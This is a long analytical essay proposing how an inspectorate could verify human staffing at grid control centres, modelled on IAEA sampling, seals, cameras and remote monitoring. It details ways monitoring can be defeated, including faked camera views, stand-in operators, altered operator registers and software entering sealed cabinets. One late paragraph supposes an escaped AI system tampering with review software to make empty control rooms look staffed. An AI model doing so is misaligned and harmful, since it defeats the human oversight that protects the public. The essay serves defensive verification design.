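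Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how much such entries can change. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative difference of 206 kilograms between the plutonium estimated to be in the used fuel sent there and the plutonium measured at the plant. A few months later it reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, attributing 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to decay and 12 to pieces of metal cladding left over from the fuel. Each explanation is physically reasonable, but Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could have derived such precise figures from material so hard to measure.

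Part of the difference may come from errors in reactor operators' calculations of how much plutonium their used fuel contains. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, blame the discrepancies partly on poor calculations, and studies of the plant's past data found errors characteristic of each type of reactor. An honest adjustment can therefore be necessary, and if an inspectorate refused all adjustments, its accounts would stay wrong permanently.

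Leave and waivers need different treatment. Leave explains why a particular person is absent, but someone else should then be filling the post. Only a waiver excuses an empty post. If the company could account for an empty post by entering "operator on sick leave", the number of operators required per shift would depend on how many were ill.

The IAEA's bookkeeping rules offer a way to control both. A correction must identify the earlier entry it changes, so an inspector can see what the facility first reported. When a plant stores waste containing material it cannot currently recover, that material leaves the inventory but remains under safeguards. Similarly, an operator on long-term leave should stop counting towards the available workforce but stay on the register, and should have their identity checked again on returning.

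Each waiver should state the post, the hours, the reason and the official who approved it, and should expire automatically. Inspectors could then check a sample against outside evidence, such as weather records and road closures if the company cites a flood. The inspectorate should also count the waivers, because 38 a year, every year, would suggest that the company employs too few people, even if each waiver is reasonable on its own.

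### How many shifts to check

The IAEA rarely measures every container. It chooses a random sample large enough to give a set chance of including at least one that the state has falsified. The basic formula is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items and n is the number to check, rounded up. β is the accepted chance of missing the violation, so a 95 per cent chance of detection means β = 0.05. D is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to the amount inspectors want to detect.

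If 100 containers hold 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a state must empty at least four to remove 8 kilograms, so D is 4. Inspectors must check 44 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those four.

The state could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only three, but they would have to notice that a container was 5 per cent short. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking for this reason. Counting and simple tests reveal items that are missing altogether. Weighing and radiation measurements, accurate to a few per cent, reveal items missing a substantial part. To find small shortages, inspectors take samples for laboratory analysis, which is typically accurate to better than 1 per cent.

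Staffing violations span the same range, from an empty control room that anyone can recognise to a stand-in whom an inspector can detect only by checking identities.

For the control centre, each of the year's 1,095 shifts is an item, and D is the number of shifts that break the rule. The table gives the number of checks needed for three detection probabilities. The IAEA's highest standard level is 90 per cent, and its advisory group recommended a range with 95 per cent at the top.

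| Shifts in violation | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (about 5% of the year) | 14 checks | 45 checks | 59 checks |
| 11 (about 1%) | 67 checks | 207 checks | 262 checks |
| 1 | 548 checks | 986 checks | 1,041 checks |

Sampling is an efficient way to detect habitual understaffing. If a company breaks the rule on one shift in 20, little more than one random check a week over a year will probably expose it, and the inspectorate could manage that at a small number of facilities. A single unstaffed shift may be more dangerous, but sampling is almost useless for catching it, because inspectors would have to check nearly every shift in the year to be 95 per cent sure of including it.

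The figures also hold only if every check on a bad shift detects the violation. Suppose that on each of the 55 bad shifts a post is empty for only two of the eight hours, and that inspectors arrive at a random moment. A check on a bad shift then has a one in four chance of finding the post empty. Fifty-nine checks would give only a 53 per cent chance of detection, and it would take about 233 checks to restore that to 95 per cent.

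### A past shift cannot be measured again

The formula was designed for objects that stay in place. If inspectors doubt a drum's measurement, they can open the drum again a month later. They can also choose which drums to measure after the state has submitted its complete list, so the state must make any false entries without knowing which drums inspectors will check.

Lost nuclear material may turn up after a long delay. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked for eight months, while several safety detectors were malfunctioning, before the company's accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005. The leaked solution, containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, had accumulated inside the plant, where workers could find and measure it. Kuperman and colleagues still treat this as a failure of accountancy, and they are right about the delay, because the detection goal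 was one month and the plant's owner had earlier advertised near-real-time accounts.

Inspectors cannot observe a shift after it ends, so the inspectorate can make its 59 checks only by being present during the shift or by relying on records of it.

Live checks lack a protection that IAEA sampling has, because the company does not have to commit itself to a violation before the inspectors choose a shift. It can wait to see whether they come, and if the guard at the gate delays them for 20 minutes, it may have time to fill the empty posts. The inspectorate would have to choose shifts secretly and at random, including nights and holidays, and its staff would need to reach the control room within minutes. It would also have to avoid fixed quotas that the company could work out, since a company that knew inspectors came five times a month could leave posts empty after the fifth visit without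 being caught.

With records, the inspectorate can restore the original order. The company submits its attendance data at the end of every shift, and the inspectors choose which shifts to examine only after the company can no longer change the data. If the company could still edit the log after learning which 59 shifts the inspectors had chosen, the sample would prove nothing. A computer can test all 1,095 shifts for impossible rosters or missing entries, so the inspectorate needs sampling only for slower work, such as interviewing operators or comparing the attendance log with telephone recordings.

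A log that can't be altered later can still contain false entries, for example when an operator swipes a colleague's badge. The best defence is to keep many records that a violator would have to falsify consistently. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied data from paper chart recorders attached to 25 tanks. Although the recorders belonged to the operator and had no special protection, Ehinger and Johnson consider the data useful because falsifying several charts by hand so that they agreed with each other would have taken great effort.

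A control centre leaves comparable traces in its door readers, console log-ins, telephone calls to power stations and switching records at distant substations. These records are now mostly digital, so an administrator with access to all the systems might alter them together far more easily than anyone could redraw 25 paper charts. The inspectorate would therefore want some of the records from organisations that the company does not control, such as the power stations that the centre calls.

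Live visits can also test the records. An inspector who finds four people at five posts notes their identities and later checks the company's log for the same hour. If the log lists five people, the inspectorate can no longer trust its entries for shifts that no inspector visited.

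## Using seals and cameras between inspections

Inspectors who make 59 random checks a year at the invented control centre miss the other 1,036 shifts. IAEA inspectors are also absent from nuclear plants most of the time, so they leave seals and cameras there. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

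Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* says that seals and cameras give only indications of possible diversion, and that nobody can calculate a detection probability for a facility where inspectors take no quantitative measurements. A staffing inspectorate therefore couldn't use the sampling formula to calculate a detection probability from its seals and cameras. It would use them to decide which cabinets to open and which shifts to ask about.

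### The enclosure, the wire and the seal

The IAEA's 2011 equipment manual describes a sealing system as an enclosure around the item, a means of attaching the seal, such as a metal wire, and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three, because someone could cut a panel out of the back of the enclosure and weld it back in while leaving the seal and wire intact.

A training course, Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), describes the enclosure as equal in importance to the seal but "still lacking sufficient attention". One difficulty is that the companies running nuclear facilities choose their own storage containers, so the IAEA has to verify containers of many designs that it does not own. For some of them, it maps the surface of the closing weld with a laser, then scans the weld again later and compares the maps.

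An ordinary equipment cabinet would need the same care. It may have hinges with removable pins, a back panel held on by four screws and a hole in the floor for cables. Inspectors would have to secure all of these before sealing the door and check them again on every visit.

A seal also offers no physical protection, since anyone with wire cutters can open a sealed cabinet in seconds. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024) compares a seal to the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which does not keep anyone out but shows the buyer if someone has opened the bottle.

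A broken seal is still a useful warning after inspectors have been away for a long time. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that IAEA head Rafael Grossi's first goal for any return to Iran was to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing.

### How the seals work

The IAEA has used the metal cap seal since 1966, when it adapted a seal from the US tax authority. An inspector loops a wire through the lid or door, secures both ends inside the seal and snaps a copper cap onto the base. The inside of each cap carries random scratches and smears of solder, which the agency photographs before issuing the seal. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph, so a forger would have to reproduce the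 scratches exactly.

This is cheap and sturdy, but the result comes only after the inspector has travelled home. White and colleagues point out that leaving a seal on a container for longer also gives an adversary more time to plan an attack, and keeping a design in service for longer gives them more time to exploit any flaw in it.

The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal cap with a field verifiable passive seal, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The new seal is no larger than a coin and needs no battery. The IAEA makes it from aluminium and polycarbonate and etches patterns into the parts so that nobody can copy or swap them unnoticed. Inspectors check it on the spot with a handheld reader, which also records who attached the seal, where and when.

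The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a cable of many thin optical fibres. As the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into the cable then produces a pattern of bright and dark points unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. According to Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, inspectors use about 2,000 of these seals a year, typically alongside metal caps for extra reliability.

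All these seals are passive, so they can show that someone opened a container but not when. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about every 125 milliseconds and records the date, time and duration of any opening. The fibre core is 9 micrometres wide, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between two pulses.

Someone might attack the electronics instead of the loop to extract the cryptographic keys and build a counterfeit that always reports a closed loop. Microswitches protect the EOSS housing, and a foil of very fine wires inside it detects drilling. If anyone opens the housing, the seal erases its keys and becomes unusable. An internal battery that lasts about ten years keeps enough power in reserve for the erasure.

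The IAEA has also begun to replace the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

Designers also have to avoid false alarms, because an inspectorate that accused a government because of one would soon lose its credibility. White and colleagues built a transparent prototype seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in, so that an inspector can see tampering at a glance. The beads turned black when the team drilled into it. But prototypes with openings for the wire also darkened by themselves, and after three or four months some looked tampered with.

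### Sealing a control centre's automation

The IAEA already seals critical equipment at nuclear facilities as well as nuclear material, so sealing a controller would not differ much from current practice. Seals are best suited to control centres where an automatic mode is installed but disabled. A seal on the cabinet door alone would not reveal that someone had turned that mode on with a password.

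If the company removed the circuit board that links the controller to the breakers, inspectors could seal the empty slot and the box where the board is stored. The company would then have to break two seals to restore the automation with that board.

The type of seal determines how much inspectors can learn about an opening. If they find a broken passive seal on a monthly visit, the automation may have been running for a day or for four weeks. An electronic seal records when the cabinet was opened and for how long. Inspectors could accept a two-hour opening that matches a repair report more readily than an unexplained ten-minute opening at 3 a.m. If the seal also transmits to the inspectorate, it can raise an alarm while the cabinet is still open.

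Cables need protection as well as cabinets. Where an instrument does not authenticate its own data, the IAEA runs the cable through metal conduit, which inspectors check for damage. The line that carries commands from the control room could be protected the same way, although the table shows that every such measure can be bypassed.

| Item at the control centre | Suitable seal | What could happen without breaking it |
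|---|---|---|
| Cabinet with the disabled controller | Electronic | New software reaches the controller over the network |
| Circuit board in storage | Passive | The company buys a duplicate |
| Unused network port | Passive, on a locked cover | A computer connects through a port that is in use |
| Conduit around the command cable | Passive, at each joint | Software sends commands from an operator's console |

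#### Opening a sealed cabinet for repairs

Equipment fails at night and on holidays, and the company cannot wait a week for an inspector while part of the grid is out of control. Nuclear facilities have a related problem. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* considers Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where staff will move sealed casks almost daily for decades. Sending an inspector for every seal would overwhelm the IAEA. The IAEA currently lets facility staff apply seals or remove them, but not both.

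The same division of tasks would work at a control centre, with staff allowed to remove seals but not attach them. Staff who could do both might open a cabinet, rewire it and reseal it before an inspector arrived. Under this rule, the cabinet stays visibly unsealed until an inspector returns, checks the contents and reseals it. Electronic seals make the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors can compare the recorded openings with the repairs the company declared.

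The inspectorate would have to keep count of these repairs, because a company that breaks the seal on the same controller every month either has a faulty controller or wants access to it.

#### Software that passes through the seal

Software can enter a sealed cabinet through a network cable without breaking the seal, whereas plutonium has to be physically removed from its container. The company also has good reason to allow software updates, because control software has security flaws and a rule that prevented updates would leave the grid open to attack.

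Some industrial controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their programs, and inspectors could seal it in the locked position between approved updates. They could also check the installed software against the declared version by computing a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

A controller running altered software could report the digest that inspectors expect, so inspectors would need to read the controller's memory with their own equipment. The company may resist this for fear of damage or espionage. Even if the digest matched, inspectors would still need to check the controller's settings and permissions.

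Someone could run the automation on an ordinary office computer, outside the sealed cabinet, and send its commands through an operator's console. Seals are therefore much better at keeping removed hardware out of service than at keeping software inactive. A treaty that relied on seals to keep programs disabled would give governments more confidence than the evidence justifies.

### What the IAEA's cameras record

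The IAEA's cameras take still pictures rather than continuous film, which saves battery power and makes the record easier to review. Fournier gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on the facility. The agency sets the interval so that the camera will take at least two pictures of any moved item, which is enough to show its direction. In a store where the company needs a crane to lift anything, the interval can be long.

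A tamper-indicating housing protects the camera, and a secure core inside holds the optical sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic keys. The camera authenticates each image with a code computed from the image and a secret key. If someone later changes the image, the code no longer matches.

Sandia National Laboratories recommend authenticating data in the sensor itself, so that the data can then pass through ordinary commercial equipment and still serve as evidence. They prefer digital signatures, which use a private key to sign and a public key to check. With the public key, the company and its government can confirm that a picture is genuine but cannot forge one. If there were a single shared key, anyone able to check pictures could also make false ones.

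#### Finding the pictures that matter

Reviewing surveillance pictures used to be unpleasant work. Richter recalls inspectors developing the film in hotel bathtubs and sinks. Today a camera can be set to take a picture only when something triggers it, such as a change in the scene, a radiation reading or the opening of an electronic seal. Richter estimates that triggers can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20.

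Software then picks out movement for an inspector to examine. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software for this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and reports that it saves inspectors substantial time.

If the lights fail, the camera cannot take a usable picture and software cannot recover one later. This leaves the record inconclusive, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup. A grid control centre would need one too, because its lights are most likely to fail during a blackout, when inspectors would most want to know who was in control. An inconclusive record does not show that anyone broke the rule, but a company whose lights often fail at night should have to explain why.

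The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems were more than 99.9 per cent available in the year to June 2025. It bases this figure on failures per use of a system, not hours lost. But if a camera were out of action for 0.1 per cent of a year, the gap would be almost nine hours, longer than an eight-hour shift. A gap of that length matters little in a store where casks sit for decades, but in a control room it could include the entire period that inspectors needed to see.

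Governments can also end surveillance. Iran called on the IAEA to dismantle cameras at its nuclear sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*.

### Where cameras would help at a control centre

The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas, where few normal activities could look like the removal of material. A control centre's equipment room is similar. Technicians enter it only occasionally, so a camera facing the sealed cabinets would record little besides the visits that inspectors care about. The electronic seal on a cabinet could trigger the camera, so that each device backs up the other. The IAEA often uses such pairs where material is hard to reach, and it chooses the devices so that no single fault or trick can defeat both.

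The control room itself is much harder to monitor by camera. Staff move around as they work, so a motion trigger would go off all day. Taking a picture every minute instead would produce 525,600 pictures a year from each camera, so the inspectorate would need software to count the people at the five posts and flag any picture with fewer than five.

If the rule allowed a post to stand empty for 15 minutes, a camera taking a picture every seven and a half minutes would record any longer absence at least twice. If the rule never allowed the whole room to be empty, the interval would have to be much shorter, because software can issue many switching commands in seven minutes.

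Cameras could also make surprise visits harder to defeat. Sandia National Laboratories built a surveillance system for the nuclear inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina run jointly. Its inspectors may need up to two hours to reach the right part of a plant after announcing themselves, and the cameras take pictures often enough to record what happens during that delay. If a guard at the control centre kept inspectors talking at the gate for 20 minutes, similar cameras could show two operators hurrying in before the inspectors reached the control room.

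Inspectors need evidence from the control system to determine whether the software or the people at the consoles are giving the commands, because camera images cannot show this.

### A monitored door instead of a seal

Seals are unsuitable for monitoring staff, who have to come and go. The closest equivalent is a monitored entrance with identity checks. A reader at the door could confirm that each person arriving is on the authorised list, while a camera takes two pictures to show which way they are walking. The inspectorate would have a running count of the people inside. At a shift change, the count might rise from five to ten for 15 minutes and should then fall back to five.

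The count will be wrong if someone leaves by another exit. Fire exits have to open freely, and a seal allows this because it provides no physical protection. An electronic loop across the door would not delay anyone escaping a fire, but it would record each time the door was opened and for how long.

The inspectorate could use laser curtains to monitor wider gaps. The IAEA uses them at some storage sites to detect intrusion into a defined area instead of sealing every cask. By the end of 2024, five facilities in four states had one.

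The count at the door would be correct even if all five operators had left their posts to sleep in the break room. Cameras at the posts would show that they were empty, but images clear enough to count people may be too coarse to identify them. An inspectorate would therefore want both door records to identify the operators and cameras to show how many posts are filled.

### Privacy and secrets on the screens

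A camera that photographs five operators every minute also records when they eat, yawn and quarrel. Employers could use the pictures to discipline them, and leaked pictures would be as dangerous to the operators as a leaked roster. Trade unions would be right to object to such a system, and if operators hated it, the jobs that the rule protects could become harder to fill.

One reply is to let fewer images leave the building. Software inside the sealed camera could report only the number of people at each post, keep the pictures encrypted on site and delete them after a few months. Opening a picture could require two keys, one held by the state and one by the inspectorate. The state might refuse to use its key when inspectors needed it, so the treaty would have to treat a refused picture as an unexplained gap in the record.

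Another option is to use sensors that do not take ordinary pictures. *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification resource mobilization priorities* lists non-optical surveillance among the capabilities the IAEA wants for future camera systems. A heat or depth sensor could show that someone is sitting at a desk without showing their face. It could not distinguish an operator from a cleaner sitting at the same desk, so the identity check at the door would have to be reliable.

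The screens may show which lines are overloaded and which substations a saboteur should attack, so no government will let an international body photograph them every minute. A camera facing the operators would record only the backs of their monitors. Where a wall display is in view, covering part of the lens with a metal plate would be better than blurring the image later, because the company can see what the plate covers and does not have to trust the inspectorate's software.

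Blocking the camera's view of the screens protects secrets but also removes some evidence. If five people sat at consoles that no longer controlled anything, the camera would still show five filled posts. Inspectors would have to test the consoles when they visited.

Privacy seems to me the wrong reason to reject cameras outright, since the inspectorate needs much less information than a camera can collect.

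### Faking what the camera sees

Image signing protects a picture from the moment the camera takes it, so inspectors can detect if someone later edits the file or substitutes a synthetic video. Sandia National Laboratories also warns that attackers could delete, delay or replay genuine data. Time stamps and serial numbers on the signed images would expose most of these attacks.

These measures don't help if someone puts a screen in front of the lens, because the camera would still sign the images it records. Sandia National Laboratories therefore says that an inspectorate must authenticate the scene in front of the camera, as well as the camera and the communication link.

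Faking a camera's view used to be easier in a nuclear store than in a control room. A single photograph can stand in for a row of casks that never moves, but a fake control room has to show people shifting in their chairs, changing places and going home at the right time. Software can now generate such scenes, so the movement in a control room no longer offers much protection against fake footage.

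In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to attach to its cameras, which could detect a screen placed in front of the lens to show fake video. If the operators' desks are four metres away and the laser measures 20 centimetres, something is blocking the view. A second camera at another angle would also help, because the forger would have to produce two matching videos and install two screens. The inspectorate could also equip the room with a sealed lamp that flashes in a secret, changing sequence. Old footage would not contain the right flashes, although fast software might copy them into a live fake.

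An inspector on a surprise visit can photograph the room and compare the photo with the picture the fixed camera took in the same minute. This may be the most useful check, even though it is the least technical.

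## Monitoring staffing when no inspector is present

A camera can show that something moved but not whether it was radioactive. The IAEA therefore combines cameras with instruments that continuously measure radiation, temperature or flow, and inspectors examine the data together. A staffing inspectorate would also need to combine cameras with other sources of data, because an image of people at their desks does not show who they are.

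### How the IAEA follows a fuel bundle

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, refuel while running. Operators replace fuel bundles several times a day, so inspectors would have to live at the plant to count the used ones in person. The IAEA uses instruments instead. A typical CANDU reactor has about 20 sensors, according to Fournier.

The IAEA's 2011 equipment manual describes the main instruments for monitoring used fuel when no inspector is present. Neutron and gamma-ray detectors at the reactor core register used fuel as it comes out. On the way to the storage pond, a bundle counter records how many bundles pass and in which direction, even when two travel together. Another monitor covers openings through which used fuel should not normally leave, and indicates only whether any has passed through.

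A computer in a tamper-indicating cabinet stores the readings on site, with backup power for short outages. Like the IAEA's cameras, the system authenticates and time-stamps its data. Encryption then stops outsiders from reading the data in transit to Vienna, usually over an ordinary internet connection. The manual ranks authenticity above secrecy, which makes sense because data from an unknown source are useless as evidence, even if they were kept secret.

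The instruments also report their own condition, including battery level, temperature, free storage space and signs of tampering. Computers in Vienna collect these reports every night so that technicians can fix a fault before data are lost. The reports also need protection, because an attacker who learned that a backup battery had failed would know that cutting the main power would stop the instrument.

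The operator declares which bundles it has moved. An inspector compares this declaration with a summary of the radiation data and looks for movements that do not match. If the radiation level jumps at an unexpected time, camera pictures from the same minute may show the cause.

Inspectors review remote monitoring data periodically rather than live. In 2011 they reviewed verification data only every few weeks, while technicians checked equipment health daily, with delays of up to three working days. That schedule is acceptable for fuel that cools in a pond for about five years, but a control room could be empty for a whole night and fully staffed again long before inspectors reviewed the data. A staffing inspectorate would need something similar to the faster, more automated system the IAEA is developing for Finland's spent-fuel repository and two facilities in Japan.

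The IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023, up from 137 in 2018 (IAEA, 2020). The number of cameras fell over the same period, from 1,563 to 1,376. Remote monitoring is still the exception, since inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists wider use of remote monitoring as a priority.

Unattended monitoring is especially useful where inspectors have trouble getting in. Monitoring at Ukraine's central store for used reactor fuel, on the Chornobyl site, depends on unattended instruments that send their data off site. Three power stations have resumed shipping fuel there after the war stopped deliveries in 2022.

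### Sharing an instrument without sharing trust

Installing separate instruments for the plant and the inspectorate is expensive and takes up space. At one plutonium facility, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that the IAEA also uses. The detectors measure changes in the amount of plutonium in the process area, which both the operator and the IAEA want to know. The IAEA uses authentication to validate the results because it does not own the equipment.

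A control centre could share its door reader in the same way. The reader would sign each record with a private key before the data left its sealed housing, then send identical copies to the company and the inspectorate. Each side could check the signatures with the public key. The reader would have to generate the private key internally, because anyone who supplied the key could keep a copy and forge records.

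Suppose the company's copy of record 4,812 shows an operator arriving at 9:52 p.m., but the inspectorate's copy shows the arrival at 11:30 p.m. Only the version that the reader produced should have a valid signature, so the two sides can settle the dispute without trusting each other's computers. If one copy skips from 4,811 to 4,813, someone has lost or deleted a record, and the other copy may still contain it. If both versions of 4,812 have valid signatures, the reader is faulty or someone has extracted its key, and neither side can rely on the reader's data.

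A signature does not prove that the reader identified the right person. Both sides would have to examine the hardware and software before sealing the housing, then jointly test the reader on people whose identities they already knew.

They also have to agree on when the company may see the data. The IAEA generally does not give states detailed data from its own equipment, partly because an operator who knew the readings and their usual errors could write false declarations that always fell within the margin of error. When it does agree to share data, it can require a declaration first. Under an automated system introduced in 2009, the operator or the state submits an encrypted declaration, and the IAEA releases the matching data only after a computer checks that the declaration is valid.

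For staffing, the company would submit its roster before the shift and its attendance record immediately afterwards. It would receive the inspectorate's sensor data only after submitting both, so that it could not write an attendance record to match the data. This order cannot apply to the door reader, because the company needs the reader's data immediately to decide whom to let in. At least one other instrument should therefore belong to the inspectorate alone.

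### What to install at the control centre

For the invented control centre, the inspectorate could compare the declared roster with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at the entrance | Which authorised people came in, and when | Where they went inside, or whether they left by another exit |
| Occupancy sensor at each post | Whether someone is there, and for how long | Who it is, and whether they are awake |
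| Console activity | Whether a console is in use, and under whose login | Who or what is using it |

Suppose the roster puts operator 17 at post 3 from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The door reader records the operator's arrival at 9:52, the occupancy sensor detects someone at the post at 9:58, and operator 17 logs in at 10:01. Starting at 2:10 a.m., the sensor detects nobody at the post for 40 minutes. The console is idle during that time, and the door reader records nobody leaving. The operator is probably still in the building but has exceeded the 15-minute grace period by 25 minutes.

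On another night, the door reader has no record of operator 17 entering, but someone is at post 3 using that operator's login. Either the reader failed or a stand-in is at the console. The occupancy sensor alone would have shown a normal shift, because it detects only that someone is at the post.

Console activity is the hardest of the three to interpret, because an attentive operator may not need to touch the keyboard for an hour on a quiet night. The console could prompt the operator to respond at irregular intervals, as some trains do to check that the driver is alert, but a simple program could supply the response. Keyboard activity is therefore not enough to show that a particular person issued a command.

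The inspectorate does not need to send all these data abroad. At some uranium enrichment plants, an IAEA monitor checks that the gas in the pipes is low-enriched and reports to the agency twice a day. It sends an alarm if it cannot confirm this or develops a fault, but it does not transmit detailed measurements. A computer at the control centre could similarly confirm that all five posts matched the roster and keep the names and times on site in case inspectors needed them. It is just as important that faults and missing messages raise an alarm, as faults do with the enrichment monitor, because otherwise the company could hide an empty room by unplugging the sensor.

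### Fifty-five false alarms a year

Suppose the system raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of properly filled posts. The control centre fills 5,475 posts a year, so the system would raise about 55 false alarms there annually. Across one hundred similar centres, it would raise about 5,475 false alarms a year, or 15 a day. If an analyst needed two hours to resolve each one, the work would take about 11,000 hours a year and require seven full-time analysts.

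The inspectorate could afford seven analysts, but they might stop taking the alarms seriously. If one post in 1,000 was empty and the system caught 90 per cent of these cases, the centre would have about five genuine alarms a year alongside the 55 false ones. An analyst who had dismissed 11 alarms in a row could easily dismiss the twelfth even if it were genuine.

The inspectorate should therefore respond to a single alarm with a question, and look for patterns over the year. If false alarms occur independently, a centre that averages 55 a year should usually have between 40 and 70. A centre with 90 would need a closer look, as would one whose alarms all fell on Sunday nights. A centre with only five might have excellent equipment, or the company might have found a way to feed the sensors false signals.

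Combining instruments can reduce false alarms. The table assumes that each instrument raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of filled posts and misses 10 per cent of violations, and that their errors are independent. These rates are illustrative.

| When the system raises an alarm | False alarms a year at one centre | At 100 centres | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument, used alone | 55 | 5,475 | 10% |
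| Both of two instruments | 0.5 | 55 | 19% |
| Either of two instruments | 109 | 10,895 | 1% |
| At least two of three instruments | 1.6 | 163 | 2.8% |

If an alarm counts only when both instruments raise it, the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000. But the system then misses any violation that either instrument misses, so it detects only 90 per cent of 90 per cent, or 81 per cent, of violations. Accepting an alarm from either instrument increases both detections and false alarms.

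Requiring alarms from two of the three instruments appears to be the best choice when all three can detect the same violation, because it produces far fewer false alarms than a single instrument and also misses fewer violations. At the control centre, this condition is not met. The door reader cannot detect that an authorised operator is asleep in the break room, so the occupancy sensor and the console log must both raise an alarm, and the share of violations missed rises from 2.8 per cent to 19 per cent.

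A stand-in who sits at the post and uses the real operator's login would trigger only the identity check, so an alarm rule that requires two of the three checks to trigger would almost always miss the substitution.

The inspectorate should set a separate alarm rule for each kind of violation. A failed identity check should trigger an alarm by itself, even if that causes more false alarms. For a short absence from a post, the system could wait until both the occupancy sensor and the console log indicate the absence. If the whole room appears empty, a signal from either one should be enough, because the inspectorate could tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing an empty room.

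### When the instruments fail together

Multiplying the error rates works only if the instruments err independently. Suppose the occupancy sensor and the console log share a power supply, and faults in it cause half of each instrument's false alarms. Requiring both to agree would then leave about 27 false alarms a year from the shared faults alone, rather than one every two years.

Missed violations increase in the same way. If half of each instrument's misses come from a shared cause, a system that accepts an alarm from either one will miss about 5 per cent of violations instead of 1 per cent.

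Those figures still cover only accidental failures. A company that wanted to hide violations would look for a weakness that all the instruments share and use it every time. One such weakness could be the register of authorised operators. If an administrator replaced operator 17's stored fingerprint with a stand-in's, the door reader would admit the stand-in and the console would accept the login. The occupancy sensor would correctly show a filled post, and all the records would match the roster. Adding more instruments that used the same register would not reveal the substitution.

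The IAEA chooses paired seals and cameras so that one trick cannot defeat both. A staffing inspectorate would have to apply the same principle to power supplies, clocks, networks, software suppliers and the register of operators. Inspectors could enrol operators in person and keep their own signed copy of the register, so that an administrator could not replace someone on it unnoticed.

Tests are the best way to find out how often the instruments fail. The IAEA runs each unattended system on simulated signals for at least 90 days before installing it. The control centre would fill 1,350 posts in 90 days, and if 1 per cent of these led to a false alarm, there would be about 14. An on-site trial of that length before the treaty took effect would therefore give a rough estimate of the workload.

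To estimate how often the monitoring system misses violations, inspectors could ask operators to leave their posts for 20 minutes at agreed times while colleagues covered for them elsewhere in the room. If the system detected every one of 22 such absences, the inspectorate could be about 90 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one in ten absences of this kind. The inspectorate would learn little about how well the system detects deliberate deception by a company. To test that, it would need a team of its own staff to try to get a stand-in past the sensors.

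### Software that looks for people

Nobody could examine every picture and sensor reading from 100 control centres, so software would do most of the review. The IAEA has started using image-recognition software at nuclear facilities in Canada. It has since built this software into its new program for reviewing surveillance images and is adding another object-detection method, with support from the European Commission. A separate package for processing and reviewing instrument data was authorised for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

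The agency also gave its safeguards staff a chatbot that runs offline on the agency's computers. It helps with administrative work, a sensible place to start because a mistake there is unlikely to end up in a report about a government.

In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside AI experts to Vienna to discuss further uses of AI. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) summarises their ideas. Models that handle both images and text might detect unexpected movements of nuclear material. Other software could warn of failing cameras, and combining data from several kinds of sensor could give analysts more complete information. The experts also discussed the risks of fake images and video, misleading training data and systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain. The report concludes that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards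 conclusions.

AI has improved greatly since that workshop, so accuracy is becoming a weaker reason to keep people in charge of the conclusions. Accountability is a stronger reason, because a government accused of breaking a treaty will want to question whoever reached that finding, and other governments will want to know that a person has examined the evidence.

If an AI system that had escaped its developers' control could also alter the inspectorate's review software, it could make every control room appear fully staffed. The software controlling the grid and the software checking for operators would then both be vulnerable to the same AI system, and the inspectorate might not discover this until it sent someone to look.

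The inspectorate could reduce this risk by using a small program that only counts people and matches them to posts. The workshop report notes that small, targeted systems can be more reliable than general-purpose ones. The program should run on isolated computers and come from a different supplier than the grid's control software. The inspectorate should test each update before installing it, because an update could change what the program counts as a person.

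Analysts should check some of the shifts that the software has cleared as well as those it has flagged. One hundred centres have 109,500 shifts a year. If analysts examined the original pictures and sensor records from 299 randomly chosen cleared shifts over the year, or about six a week, and found no mistakes, the inspectorate could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the year's clearances were wrong.

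However, 1 per cent of 109,500 is 1,095 shifts, as many as one control centre works in a year. The checks can show that the software is generally reliable, but they would probably miss a single falsified night. Analysts should therefore choose some extra shifts to check themselves, such as those during blackouts, holidays or major software changes, when operators' absence would matter most.

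## Showing that the people present issue the commands

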